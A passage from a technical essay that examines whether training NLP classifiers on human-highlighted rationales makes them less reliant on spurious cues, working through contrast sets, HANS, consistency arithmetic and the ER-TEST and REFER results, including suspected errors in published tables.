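The results for BERT do not carry over to large language models that answer from a prompt without fine-tuning. In a related test, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns or all verbs from inference examples and compared large models' answers with the original labels. Without nouns, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. On ANLI, a dataset of examples that fooled existing models, they kept only 26% and 25%. Large models can thus recover many MNLI labels from fragments of the text, either by using shortcuts or by remembering the examples. This test differs from a contrast set because nobody established the correct labels after the nouns were removed.

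Answer bias affects these scores much as it does on HANS. With nouns removed from MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance by plain accuracy, but 49% after correcting for its preference for certain answers. HANS, the contrast sets and the human revisions have also all been public since 2019 or 2020, so a large model may have seen them during pretraining and could score well on the edited examples from memory.

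## What can a better score on edited examples prove?

If a classifier trained with rationale supervision scores higher on edited examples than one trained on labels alone, the result supports two claims without proving either. The first is that the model relies on the right words and not on spurious cues. The second is that the human highlights made the difference. Researchers need both claims to conclude that the highlights taught the model to rely on the right words.

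Edits test reliance more directly than attributions do, because reliance is defined by how predictions change when the text changes. But a classifier that changes its prediction when an editor replaces "great" with "dull" may also rely on "Spielberg".

### How a model can pass and still use a cue

Consider a linear classifier with two features:

score = 3 × sentiment + 1 × punctuation

The model labels a review positive if the score is above zero. Sentiment ranges from −1 to +1. Punctuation is +1 if the review ends in an exclamation mark and −1 if it ends in a full stop. Suppose exclamation marks are more common in positive training reviews, which makes punctuation a spurious cue. An editor reverses the sentiment of two reviews but keeps their exclamation marks.

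| Review | Sentiment | Punctuation | Score | Predicted label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film!" | +1 | +1 | 4 | positive | yes |
| "A dreadful film!" | −1 | +1 | −2 | negative | yes |
| "A decent film!" | +0.2 | +1 | 1.6 | positive | yes |
| "A so-so film!" | −0.2 | +1 | 0.4 | positive | no |

The classifier gets the strongly worded pair right, although it gives punctuation the same weight in every pair. Reversing a sentiment of strength *s* changes the score from 3*s* + 1 to −3*s* + 1, which is below zero only if *s* is greater than 1/3. If the weights are *w* for sentiment and *v* for punctuation, the classifier passes when *v*/*w* < *s*.

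A passed pair therefore puts an upper limit on the cue's weight relative to that of sentiment. Passing at *s* = 1 shows that punctuation weighs less than sentiment, and passing at *s* = 0.2 would show that it weighs less than a fifth as much. No such pair can show that punctuation has zero weight. Milder edits give tighter limits, so a contrast set full of emphatic rewrites is a weaker test.

Rationale supervision could also improve the test score without reducing the cue's weight. If it doubled the weight of sentiment to 6, "A so-so film!" would score −0.2 and the classifier would pass. Halving the weight of punctuation would produce the same labels, so a test that only counts correct labels cannot distinguish the two changes.

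Editing only the punctuation would expose the cue. Replacing the exclamation mark with a full stop lowers every score by 2. "A decent film" drops from 1.6 to −0.4 and changes label, while "A wonderful film" drops from 4 to 2 and keeps its label. Comparing the scores or probabilities before and after the edit is therefore better than counting changed labels.

*UNMASK* tests whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue by using one language model to edit the cue out of the text and another to check that the correct label is still the same. It then measures how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue falls. In MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this correlation does not show whether a model uses the word. Of ten cues that correlated with labels in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment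 data, the method found no cue that the models relied on.

Such tests cover only the cues that a person or program has identified, and contrast sets have a similar limit. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a wrong decision boundary but a pass does not confirm a right one. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows a similar gap in tests that hide part of the input. It describes versions of SNLI with planted patterns that a model can detect only by reading both sentences. A model given the full input could score perfectly by using the planted pattern, but models given only part of the input failed, which could wrongly suggest that the data had no easy patterns.

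### Cues that a model ought to use

Label-preserving edits suit cues that a model should ignore, such as the director's name, but many other cues affect the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts the director's name with the word "not". Models often treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, but nobody could label an inference pair correctly without knowing whether the word is there.

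They describe the difference with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity applies to texts that contain a feature and have a given label. It is the probability that the correct label would change if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency applies to texts that lack the feature and have a different label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the given label.

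Joshi, Pan and He define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. "Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency for a positive label, while "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency for contradiction. To estimate necessity, they had a language model replace features in 20 sampled examples and labelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, but punctuation scored far below the other two features.

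*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) similarly separates two meanings of "spurious correlation". In the first, any single word that predicts the label is spurious. In the second, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. "Spielberg" is spurious in both senses, but "not" is spurious only in the first, because it predicts contradiction partly by helping to create contradictions.

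This matters for rationale supervision because people often highlight words that are necessary but not sufficient, such as "sleeping" in the example of the swimming dog. If an editor replaces "sleeping in his bed" with "swimming", the correct label changes, and a model that treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction may change its answer just as readily as a model that compares the sentences. A better test keeps "sleeping" and edits the premise so that the dog is asleep, because a model that relies on the word alone will still answer "contradiction".

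HANS does the same for word overlap, keeping the overlap complete and varying everything else. But Joshi, Pan and He argue that the correct label can only change if some other feature of the text changes too, and a model may fail because it handles that other feature incorrectly. They compared HANS with pairs from the MNLI validation data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The table shows accuracy in percent.

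| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

Joshi, Pan and He attribute the difference to constructions such as passives and "probably", which are common in HANS but rare in MNLI. The amount of word overlap may also matter. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. BERT got 83.0% of the non-entailed pairs right when that share was between 80% and just under 100%, but only 13.3% when it was 100%. Every HANS pair has full overlap, but most high-overlap pairs in ordinary data may not.

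The failures at full overlap occurred on image captions, so unfamiliar grammar is not the only reason for low HANS scores. In one such pair, the premise is "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis is "The young man is giving the old man a hug". But the same results indicate that the shortcut applies to a narrow range of pairs, so a model that improves on HANS may behave no differently when the overlap is slightly lower.

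The distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues also helps interpret evidence from inside the models. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT with several methods that discount examples a simple shortcut model solves easily. One method raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS from 38.9% to 75.3%. Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to detect whether all the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise. This overlap was easier to detect in the improved model, where their measure of ease, which is 1 when the vectors provide no help, rose from 3.2 to 4.8.

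The improved model could produce this result without still relying on the shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He argue that a model has to represent a necessary feature in order to combine it with others, so a probe can recover "not" from the internal vectors of a model that understands "not good". They repeated the measurement with an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks they had planted in the training data. Balancing the data so that the marks no longer predicted the label reduced the measure from 47.6 to 10.2, but two other debiasing methods left it at 42.9 and 48.5. A feature's presence in the internal vectors is therefore poor evidence of harmful reliance, and the model's response to an edit is more informative.

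### What contrast consistency adds

Contrast consistency looks more demanding than accuracy, because a model has to get both members of a pair right. But when each original has one edit, the two accuracies largely determine it. Take 100 reviews, each with one edit that reverses the label, and a model that gets 90 originals and 80 edits right:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
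| Original right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model gives 90 + 80 = 170 correct answers. This total counts the 72 pairs with two correct answers twice, the 26 pairs with one correct answer once, and the 2 pairs with none not at all. Subtracting 100, or one for every pair, leaves the number of pairs with both right minus the number with both wrong: 170 − 100 = 72 − 2. Written as shares, this gives

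consistency = original accuracy + contrast accuracy − 1 + share of pairs with both wrong.

Here consistency is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 + 0.02 = 0.72. With these two accuracies, the model can get both examples wrong in 0 to 10 pairs, so consistency must be between 70% and 80%.

In a task with two labels, a good model will rarely misclassify both an original example and its edited version. It would have to call a positive review negative and the edited, negative version positive, changing its prediction in the wrong direction. When such pairs are rare, consistency is close to one less than the sum of the accuracies on the original and edited examples, so it adds little information beyond those two scores.

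Suppose rationale supervision raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on originals and from 80% to 84% on edits, while the share of pairs with both wrong stays at 2%. Consistency, the share of pairs with both right, then rises from 72% to 78%. This six-point gain is the sum of the two accuracy gains, so it provides no further evidence that the model uses the right words.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out how consistent a model should be given its accuracy. With *n* pairs and *a* correct answers in total, the number of fully correct pairs, *c*, can be at most *a*/2, rounded down. It must be at least *a* − *n*, or zero if that is negative. If every pattern of *a* correct answers is equally likely, the probability of exactly *c* fully correct pairs is

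P(*c* | *a*) = C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*),

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The factors in the numerator count the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, the half-correct pairs, and the correct member of each half-correct pair. Relative consistency is the probability that an equally accurate model would be no more consistent than the one tested.

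In their example with 100 pairs, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. The more accurate model is better on both measures, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the less accurate model. The identity above explains this. The less accurate model gets both members wrong in 15 pairs, where independent errors would give about 12. The more accurate model gets both wrong in 5 pairs, where independent errors would give about 6.

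Johnson and Marasović also find that consistency can vary only a little at a given accuracy. A five-point improvement in consistency at equal accuracy would therefore be a substantial change in how a model responds to edits. Their calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult, which they acknowledge is false. If some reviews are confusing in both versions, models will get both wrong more often and have higher relative consistency for reasons unrelated to spurious cues.

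### Other explanations for a gain

Even if a model really does respond better to edits, the human highlights may not be the reason. At least five other explanations could account for a higher score:

| Explanation | Why the score rises | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Higher accuracy overall | The model is better on all texts, edited or not | Ordinary models with equal accuracy on the original texts |
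| Regularisation | An extra penalty keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely | Random rationales, and a penalty that uses no rationales |
| Shifted label preference | The model gives the answer that the shortcut gets wrong more often | Accuracy for each label, at equal rates of predicting it |
| Training on the test's own form | The model learns the templates or the habits of the editors | Edits of a kind absent from training, and settings chosen on other data |
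| Seed luck | One training run happens to turn out well | Many seeds for both methods |

#### Accuracy and regularisation

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) report in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that when many models' out-of-distribution accuracy is plotted against their in-distribution accuracy, the points usually fall on a straight line. They call a model above the line effectively robust, and say such models are very rare. Suppose ordinary classifiers gain 1.5 points on edited reviews for every point on the originals. A rationale-supervised classifier that gains two points on the originals and three on the edits has only moved along the line.

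Researchers need to fit this line for each task. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined three tasks and 14 datasets in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They found that models that needed less training data to reach a given accuracy were more robust on average only for some tasks and modelling changes. This matters because rationales may simply help a model learn more from each example. Marking rationales also takes time, so an ordinary model trained on more labelled texts is a fair comparison.

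Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied models that answer questions about images. The common answers to each type of question differed between the training and test data. Training a model to respond to image regions that people considered important raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, but training on random regions worked as well. So did regularisation, which is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it was a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero and used no regions, and accuracy reached up to 48.9%.

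The method with human-chosen regions also lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy because a model that had learned to rely on the relevant regions should not get much worse on its training examples.

#### Label preference and the form of the test

Rajaee and colleagues' results on HANS show that a modest overall gain can hide a large shift between labels. They trained BERT together with a weak model, so that BERT would learn less from the examples the weak model could handle. Overall accuracy on HANS rose from 63.9% to 66.9%. On non-entailed pairs it rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but on entailed pairs it fell from 98.5% to 71.6%.

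Reporting both halves shows the trade-off, but not how much of it an ordinary model could achieve by answering "entailment" less readily. To check, one can raise the probability the ordinary model needs to answer "entailment" until both models give that answer equally often. If the trained model is still more accurate, label preference cannot be the whole explanation. Another option is to balance the labels during training. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) gives entailed and non-entailed examples equal total weight, so that models do not learn to favour one label because it is more common.

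Testing on entailed pairs with few shared words is a further check on a better HANS score. When less than 20% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, Rajaee and colleagues' ordinary BERT got 96.7% of non-entailed pairs right but only 55.5% of entailed ones. A general shift towards answering "non-entailment" would raise the score on non-entailed HANS pairs but lower accuracy further on these entailed pairs.

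A model can also score better because its training examples resemble the test. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained inference models on data that included human revisions. These models did not generalise better than models trained on the same amount of unrevised data, and were sometimes less robust on challenge examples. Success on kinds of examples withheld from training is better evidence. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some HANS categories from training, BERT did well on sentences that began with adverbs but failed on entailed passives.

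Rationale supervision usually adds no edited examples to the training data, but the test can still influence training if it is used to choose settings. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) reports choosing a parameter of its loss function by performance on HANS, following earlier work, because no suitable out-of-distribution validation data was available. Choosing λ this way would favour values that happen to suit the HANS templates.

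#### Seeds

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times on MNLI with different seeds. Accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

These differences may reflect real differences in strategy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the same 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. Sorting the models by their scores on the lexical-overlap part of HANS produced essentially the same groups. A run with a lucky seed may therefore rely on sentence structure more than other runs do, and this effect of the seed could be wrongly credited to rationale supervision.

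The number of seeds needed depends on the model and the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on a paraphrase task, with standard deviations in test error of 0.80 and 2.24 points respectively. HANS scores vary far more. Mendelson and Belinkov's ordinary BERT had a standard deviation of 18.8 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs over five seeds. If a rationale-supervised model varied as much over five seeds, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 18.8 × √(2/5), or about 12 points. A gain of less than about 24 points, two standard errors, could then easily be due to chance.

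## Do models trained on highlighted words do better on contrast sets?

Models trained on highlighted words often do better on contrast sets of film reviews, but their accuracy on unedited reviews rises too, and the comparison uses three training runs per method. In one experiment on natural language inference, accuracy on edited pairs was higher but contrast consistency was not. In another, accuracy was slightly lower. The most detailed evidence comes from ER-TEST.

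Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-Base, a BERT-type model that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. They trained it on SST, a dataset of short film reviews, for sentiment and on e-SNLI for inference. They combined three guided attributions (last-layer attention, input times gradient and the learned extractor UNIREX) with six explanation losses, giving 18 settings for each task. The weight λ was always 1. They compared each setting with a model trained on labels alone and averaged every result over three seeds.

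The six losses are less varied than they look. The Huber loss equals half the squared error when the mean absolute error is below 1, and importance scores here lie between 0 and 1, so it is in effect the squared error with half the weight. With UNIREX, halving the weight went along with a rise in contrast consistency on film reviews from 48.3% to 69.1%. Even a large difference in results between losses can therefore mean little.

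### Film reviews

The sentiment models were tested on the 488 IMDb reviews that Gardner and colleagues had edited, each with one change that reverses its label. The table shows the results, in percent, for the ordinary model and six of the 18 settings.

| Guided attribution | Loss | Originals | Edits | Consistency | Same label twice | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 88.39 | 85.11 | 73.90 | 25.7 | 0.4 |
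| input times gradient | absolute error | 91.12 | 89.82 | 81.48 | 18.0 | 0.5 |
| input times gradient | order loss | 86.00 | 83.40 | 69.74 | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| attention | absolute error | 91.46 | 89.41 | 81.28 | 18.3 | 0.4 |
| attention | cross-entropy | 91.33 | 89.89 | 81.76 | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| UNIREX | absolute error | 89.96 | 85.86 | 76.30 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| UNIREX | cross-entropy | 67.83 | 61.34 | 29.30 | 70.6 | 0.1 |

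The last two columns are calculated from the other three. For the ordinary model, the share of pairs with both reviews wrong is 100 minus the two accuracies plus the consistency, or 100 − 88.39 − 85.11 + 73.90 = 0.40%. In the remaining failures, the model gave both reviews the same label.

In almost every failure, the model kept its answer after an editor reversed the sentiment. Rationale supervision with absolute error reduced the share of such pairs from about 26% to 18%. Supporters of the method hope for this change, but a model that gave more weight to sentiment words would also show it, even if it relied on the director's name as much as before.

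All six attention settings had higher consistency (78% to 82%) than the ordinary model, as did five of the six settings with input times gradient. Five of the six UNIREX settings had lower consistency. Joshi and colleagues suggest that UNIREX did poorly because they had not trained it to be faithful. With cross-entropy, the UNIREX model got only 68% of the unedited IMDb reviews right, which could not have been predicted from its 94.05% accuracy on ordinary test data from SST.

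#### How much of the gain is general accuracy?

With input times gradient and absolute error, consistency rose by 7.6 points. Higher accuracy on the originals contributed 2.7 of those points, and higher accuracy on the edits contributed 4.7. Accuracy improved more on the edits, but any method that made the model better at judging IMDb reviews might have had the same effect.

In another ER-TEST experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained ordinary models on 1,000 SST examples, then added 1,229 more labelled examples, about 48 hours of annotation by their estimate. Accuracy rose from 88.02% to 89.73% on the originals and from 83.36% to 86.86% on the edits, a gain of about 2.0 points on the edits for each point on the originals. For rationale supervision with absolute error, the ratio was 1.7 with input times gradient and 1.4 with attention. By this comparison, rationales improved accuracy on the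 edits no more than their effect on the originals would predict. The comparison is rough because accuracy on the edits had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the ordinary runs with the added examples.

This test is also limited because IMDb contrast sets expose cues that a model has picked up from IMDb, and these models never trained on IMDb. The BERT model that Gardner and colleagues tested scored 9.6 points lower on the edits than on the originals, while the ordinary model in ER-TEST scored only 3.3 points lower. The ordinary model therefore had few IMDb shortcuts for the rationales to remove. Many of its errors may instead be due to the change from short reviews to long ones, and rationale supervision may have helped with that.

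#### How certain is the gain?

Joshi and colleagues used a one-sided Welch's t-test to check whether rationale supervision was better. This test compares two averages without assuming that the runs vary equally under both methods. Over three runs, the standard deviation of consistency was 4.64 points for the ordinary model and 1.86 points for the model supervised using input times gradient with absolute error. The standard error of the difference is √((4.64² + 1.86²)/3) = 2.9 points, and the gain of 7.6 points is 2.6 times as large.

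With so few runs, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 2.5 standard errors in a one-sided test and about 3.5 in a two-sided one. The result passes only the one-sided test. For attention with absolute error, the same calculation gives 2.7 standard errors, just short of the one-sided threshold of about 2.9.

The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. With 18 settings, two tasks and three scores per task, the contrast-set results alone involve 108 tests, of which about five would pass by chance if rationales did nothing. These tests also share the same three ordinary runs per task. If those runs happened to be poor, every setting would look better, so the agreement among the attention settings is weaker evidence than it seems. Three seeds are few for such variable scores, and a later study of a nearly identical setup used 15.

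One published figure is probably wrong. For input times gradient with squared error, the reported accuracies are 88.11% and 86.07%, and the consistency is 78.07%. These figures imply that the model got both reviews wrong in 3.9% of pairs, but that share is below 0.6% in every other setting and in the ordinary model. A consistency of about 74.6% would bring the share in line with the others, and would be only slightly above the ordinary model's 73.9%.

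### Inference

For inference, Joshi and colleagues used the grammar-based contrast sets that Li and colleagues had made from MNLI. The published scores, in percent, include these:

| Guided attribution | Loss | "Original accuracy" | Edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 46.15 | 43.73 | 16.84 |
| input times gradient | squared error | 54.23 | 51.95 | 16.37 |
| input times gradient | order loss | 55.26 | 52.78 | 16.20 |
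| attention | squared error | 50.56 | 56.42 | 18.87 |
| attention | Huber loss | 50.46 | 55.46 | 19.29 |

With input times gradient and squared error, accuracy seems to rise by about eight points on both originals and edits, while consistency falls slightly. But the column for the originals does not appear to contain accuracy on the originals. For the ordinary model and five of the six settings with input times gradient, its figures, including the standard deviations, are identical to the macro F1 scores on the full MNLI test data. (Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels.) Six such matches between accuracy on one set of examples and macro F1 on another are unlikely to be a coincidence.

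An earlier workshop paper by Joshi and colleagues suggests how this happened. It listed the same MNLI figures under the heading "Original", beside the accuracy on the edits. The later paper apparently kept these numbers, called them accuracy and added new settings whose figures do not match. The apparent gain on the originals is therefore a gain on MNLI as a whole, and we cannot apply the identity to these rows.

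The other two columns still conflict with the idea that the model learned to compare the sentences better. Suppose each original has one edit. The ordinary model got 43.73% of the edits right, and in 16.84% of pairs it also got the original right, which is 39% of the edits it got right. With input times gradient and squared error, the model got 51.95% of the edits right and both sentence pairs right in 16.37% of cases, so this share fell to 32%. The additional correct answers on edits therefore came where the model got the original wrong.

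This pattern could arise if the model predicted "neutral" more often. Several of Li and colleagues' edits change the correct label to "neutral", so such a model would do better on those edits and worse on originals labelled entailment or contradiction. Joshi and colleagues do not report accuracy for each label, so this is a guess. Errors in the automatically assigned labels could also lower consistency.

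The attention settings did somewhat better. The best reached 19.29% consistency, 2.5 points above the ordinary model, whose standard deviation was 3.2 points.

#### A stronger inference model

The ordinary model in ER-TEST was weak at natural language inference, with a macro F1 of 76.2% on e-SNLI and 46.2% on MNLI. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a model on e-SNLI without human highlights, and it reached 90.5% on e-SNLI and 74.8% on MNLI. The best macro F1 on MNLI with rationale supervision in ER-TEST was 55.3%, almost 20 points lower than the *REFER* model's score. Rationales may help a poorly trained model learn the task but do little for a model that has already learned it.

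REFER uses two networks. An extractor scores the words of the text and selects a fixed percentage of them, and a task model predicts the label. Training adds three losses to the usual task loss. The plausibility loss rewards the extractor for selecting the words that people highlighted. The sufficiency loss penalises the system if the task model predicts worse from the selected words alone than from the full text, and the comprehensiveness loss penalises it if deleting the selected words does not make the prediction worse. Selecting a word is all or nothing and has no ordinary gradient, so REFER uses an approximation that lets the task model's errors train the extractor as well.

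REFER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses constrain how the prediction changes when words are deleted, as Zaidan and colleagues did in 2007. REFER therefore trains the model's reliance on the selected words more directly than a loss on attention weights does. The table compares REFER with and without explanation regularisation. In the table, sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the selected words are deleted, so higher is better.

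| Test data | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Sufficiency without | Sufficiency with | Comprehensiveness without | Comprehensiveness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47% | 90.33% | 0.205 | 0.059 | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| MNLI | 74.65% | 74.10% | 0.206 | 0.109 | 0.212 | 0.310 |
| MNLI, label-preserving edits | 88.72% | 88.37% | 0.201 | 0.050 | 0.249 | 0.329 |
| MNLI, label-changing edits | 82.66% | 82.11% | 0.226 | 0.091 | 0.210 | 0.321 |
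| HANS | 67.09% | 66.06% | 0.305 | 0.071 | 0.272 | 0.320 |

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini found that accuracy fell slightly on all five test sets, although sufficiency and comprehensiveness improved on each. Accuracy rose only on 50 MNLI pairs that they had annotated themselves, from 76% to 78%, a difference of one pair. They give no standard deviations for these comparisons, so the small losses may be due to chance. But they found nothing like the eight-point gain on edited pairs that ER-TEST reported.

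The better explanation scores do not make up for this, because the training losses target the same properties that the scores measure. The scores show that the model depends more on its selected words when the others are deleted. Contrast-set edits instead change the grammar and keep a complete sentence, and the extra training did not help with those edits.

The accuracy of 82.66% on label-changing edits is surprisingly high. After ordinary training, Li and colleagues' RoBERTa-large got at most 42% right on any of their label-changing edits, so the two test sets probably contain different mixes of edits. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also do not report contrast consistency, so their results do not show whether the model got both an original and its edit right.

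The F1 overlap between the words the extractor selected and human highlights was 0.80 when the prediction was correct and 0.70 when it was wrong. Even when the model was wrong, it selected most of the words a person would have chosen, but those words alone supported its prediction less well, with a sufficiency score of 0.157 compared with 0.049 for correct predictions (lower is better). A plausible highlight is therefore only weak evidence that the prediction is correct.

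### Unedited texts and functional tests

In ER-TEST, rationale supervision improved accuracy on ordinary reviews from other sources as well as on edited texts. If it mainly taught models to respond to edits, the gains should be concentrated on the edited texts. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Movies" is the dataset of long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated.

| Guided attribution and loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
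|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| input times gradient, absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |
| attention, absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 |

Accuracy on SST, the source of the training data, hardly changed. The gain was largest on Movies, where the ordinary model's standard deviation was also largest, at 6.8 points. The gains on edited IMDb reviews, 4.3 to 4.7 points, are within the range of the gains on these unedited datasets. A general improvement on unfamiliar reviews would explain them at least as well as a specific improvement on edited reviews.

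Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that rationale supervision has little effect on in-distribution performance holds for sentiment but is doubtful for inference. Macro F1 on e-SNLI rose from 76.2% to about 79% in five of the six settings with input times gradient, and in the workshop version they marked the 79.1% with order loss as a significant improvement. The higher scores on MNLI may therefore be partly due to the models being better at inference overall.

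The functional tests, based on CheckList, are more useful for checking whether a model ignores what it should. Joshi and colleagues rescaled the failure rates and averaged them over four categories. On that average, all settings with input times gradient failed less than the ordinary model, attention had mixed results, and UNIREX failed more. Among the settings with input times gradient, order loss had the best average, although it had the lowest consistency on the IMDb contrast sets. A practitioner would therefore choose a different loss depending on which kind of test they used.

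The averages conceal which abilities changed. These are failure rates in percent for tweets about airlines, with input times gradient:

| Test | No rationales | Absolute error | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a negative statement to a positive one | 59.7 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Change a positive statement to a negative one, with distracting text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 29.1 |
| Add a negative phrase | 22.9 | 20.7 | 16.9 |
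| Replace a person's name | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Replace a place name | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The largest improvement was on an edit that reverses the sentiment. Replacing names doesn't change the correct label, but it changed the prediction slightly more often in all six settings with input times gradient than in the ordinary model. The differences are tiny and the ordinary model rarely failed, so they do not show harm, but they also provide no evidence that highlighting sentiment words makes a model ignore names.

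The inference results show the same pattern. When an entity in the hypothesis was replaced, the ordinary model failed 77% of the time, and the five rationale-supervised models listed failed between 80% and 96% of the time. When the hypothesis was negated, the ordinary model failed 51% of the time and the model that used absolute error failed 10% of the time, though the standard deviations were 32 and 16 points, respectively.

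These figures also need some caution because the published tables are inconsistent. For input times gradient with absolute error and human highlights, the failure rate for adding a word that weakens the sentiment is 27.4% in one table and 55.0% in another.

#### When the misleading words are known

Researchers can check for spurious cues more directly in hate speech detection, because they can list the words a classifier should ignore. Classifiers often label a text hateful just because it mentions a group, using a word such as "Muslim" or "gay". Joshi and colleagues used a list of such words and trained the model so that its attribution gave them low scores. For the texts mentioning each group, they calculated the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts labelled hateful. They measured bias by adding up the differences between these rates and the overall rate, so zero means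 the rates are all equal.

On data from the same forum as the training texts, this measure was 1.11 for the ordinary model. Four of the losses raised it to between 1.39 and 2.18, and only order loss lowered it, to 0.56. The losses changed it in the same directions on two other datasets. Lowering the attribution of a known cue therefore did not reliably reduce its influence on the predictions, even though these models were trained on exactly the words that mattered.

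### Cheaper and fewer highlights

Joshi and colleagues got similar accuracy with automatic marks and human highlights, which suggests that careful human reading may not be what helps. To make the automatic marks, they merged two sentiment lexicons into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases, which covered at least one token in 93% of the SST training examples. With input times gradient and absolute error, the automatic marks gave accuracy of 92.02% on Amazon, 94.10% on Yelp and 95.83% on Movies.

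They also report that the lexicon often beat human highlights on the IMDb contrast sets, but two of the figures behind this claim are impossible. Consistency can't be lower than the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. For attention with Huber loss, the reported accuracies of 91.12% and 91.94% require a consistency of at least 83.06%, but the table gives 79.58%. The consistency for input times gradient with Huber loss is also too low. Several numbers recur in different rows, which suggests copying errors. The entry for attention with absolute error is arithmetically possible, with 83.47% for the lexicon and 81.28% for human highlights.

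On the functional tests, only one lexicon setting, attention with absolute error, had a lower average failure rate than the ordinary model. The lexicon may be enough to direct the model towards sentiment words, but not to teach it how they combine with the rest of a sentence. The gains on unseen reviews do not require anyone to mark the reasons in individual texts.

Adding more highlights also did not steadily improve the results. In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues varied the share of SST examples with human highlights. They chose these examples either at random or where the ordinary model's highest importance scores were lowest. The table gives percent consistency on IMDb, using input times gradient and absolute error.

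| Examples with highlights | Chosen at random | Chosen by low importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.05 | 81.56 |
| 15% | 76.18 | 80.87 |
| 50% | 72.56 | 77.05 |

Consistency was 73.90% without highlights and 81.48% with highlights on all examples. Highlighting a random half of the examples gave a lower score than highlighting none, while highlighting a well-chosen 5% did as well as highlighting all of them. Either the choice of examples matters more than their number, or the scores are too noisy to show a trend. Scores with a random half highlighted had a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

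Since highlighting takes time, Joshi and colleagues also asked what else the annotators could have done with it. Their workers needed about 141 seconds to label an example and 110 seconds to highlight one that already had a label. Starting from 1,000 labelled examples and a consistency of 71.84%, they compared three uses of the additional time:

| Estimated time | New labels | Highlights on existing examples | New examples with both |
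|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.17 | 73.82 | 65.00 |
| 5 hours | 71.58 | 72.40 | 74.48 |
| 24 hours | 71.56 | 73.39 | 70.67 |
| 48 hours | 77.12 | 73.39 | 78.74 |

They conclude that highlights are the better use of limited annotation time. However, ten minutes was only enough to highlight five examples, and a two-point gain from five examples is more likely to be noise than a real effect. By 48 hours, new labels had overtaken highlights by almost four points. The identical scores for highlights at 24 and 48 hours are also suspicious. In 48 hours, annotators could have highlighted 1,556 examples, but only 1,000 were available.

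### Rationales as edited training data

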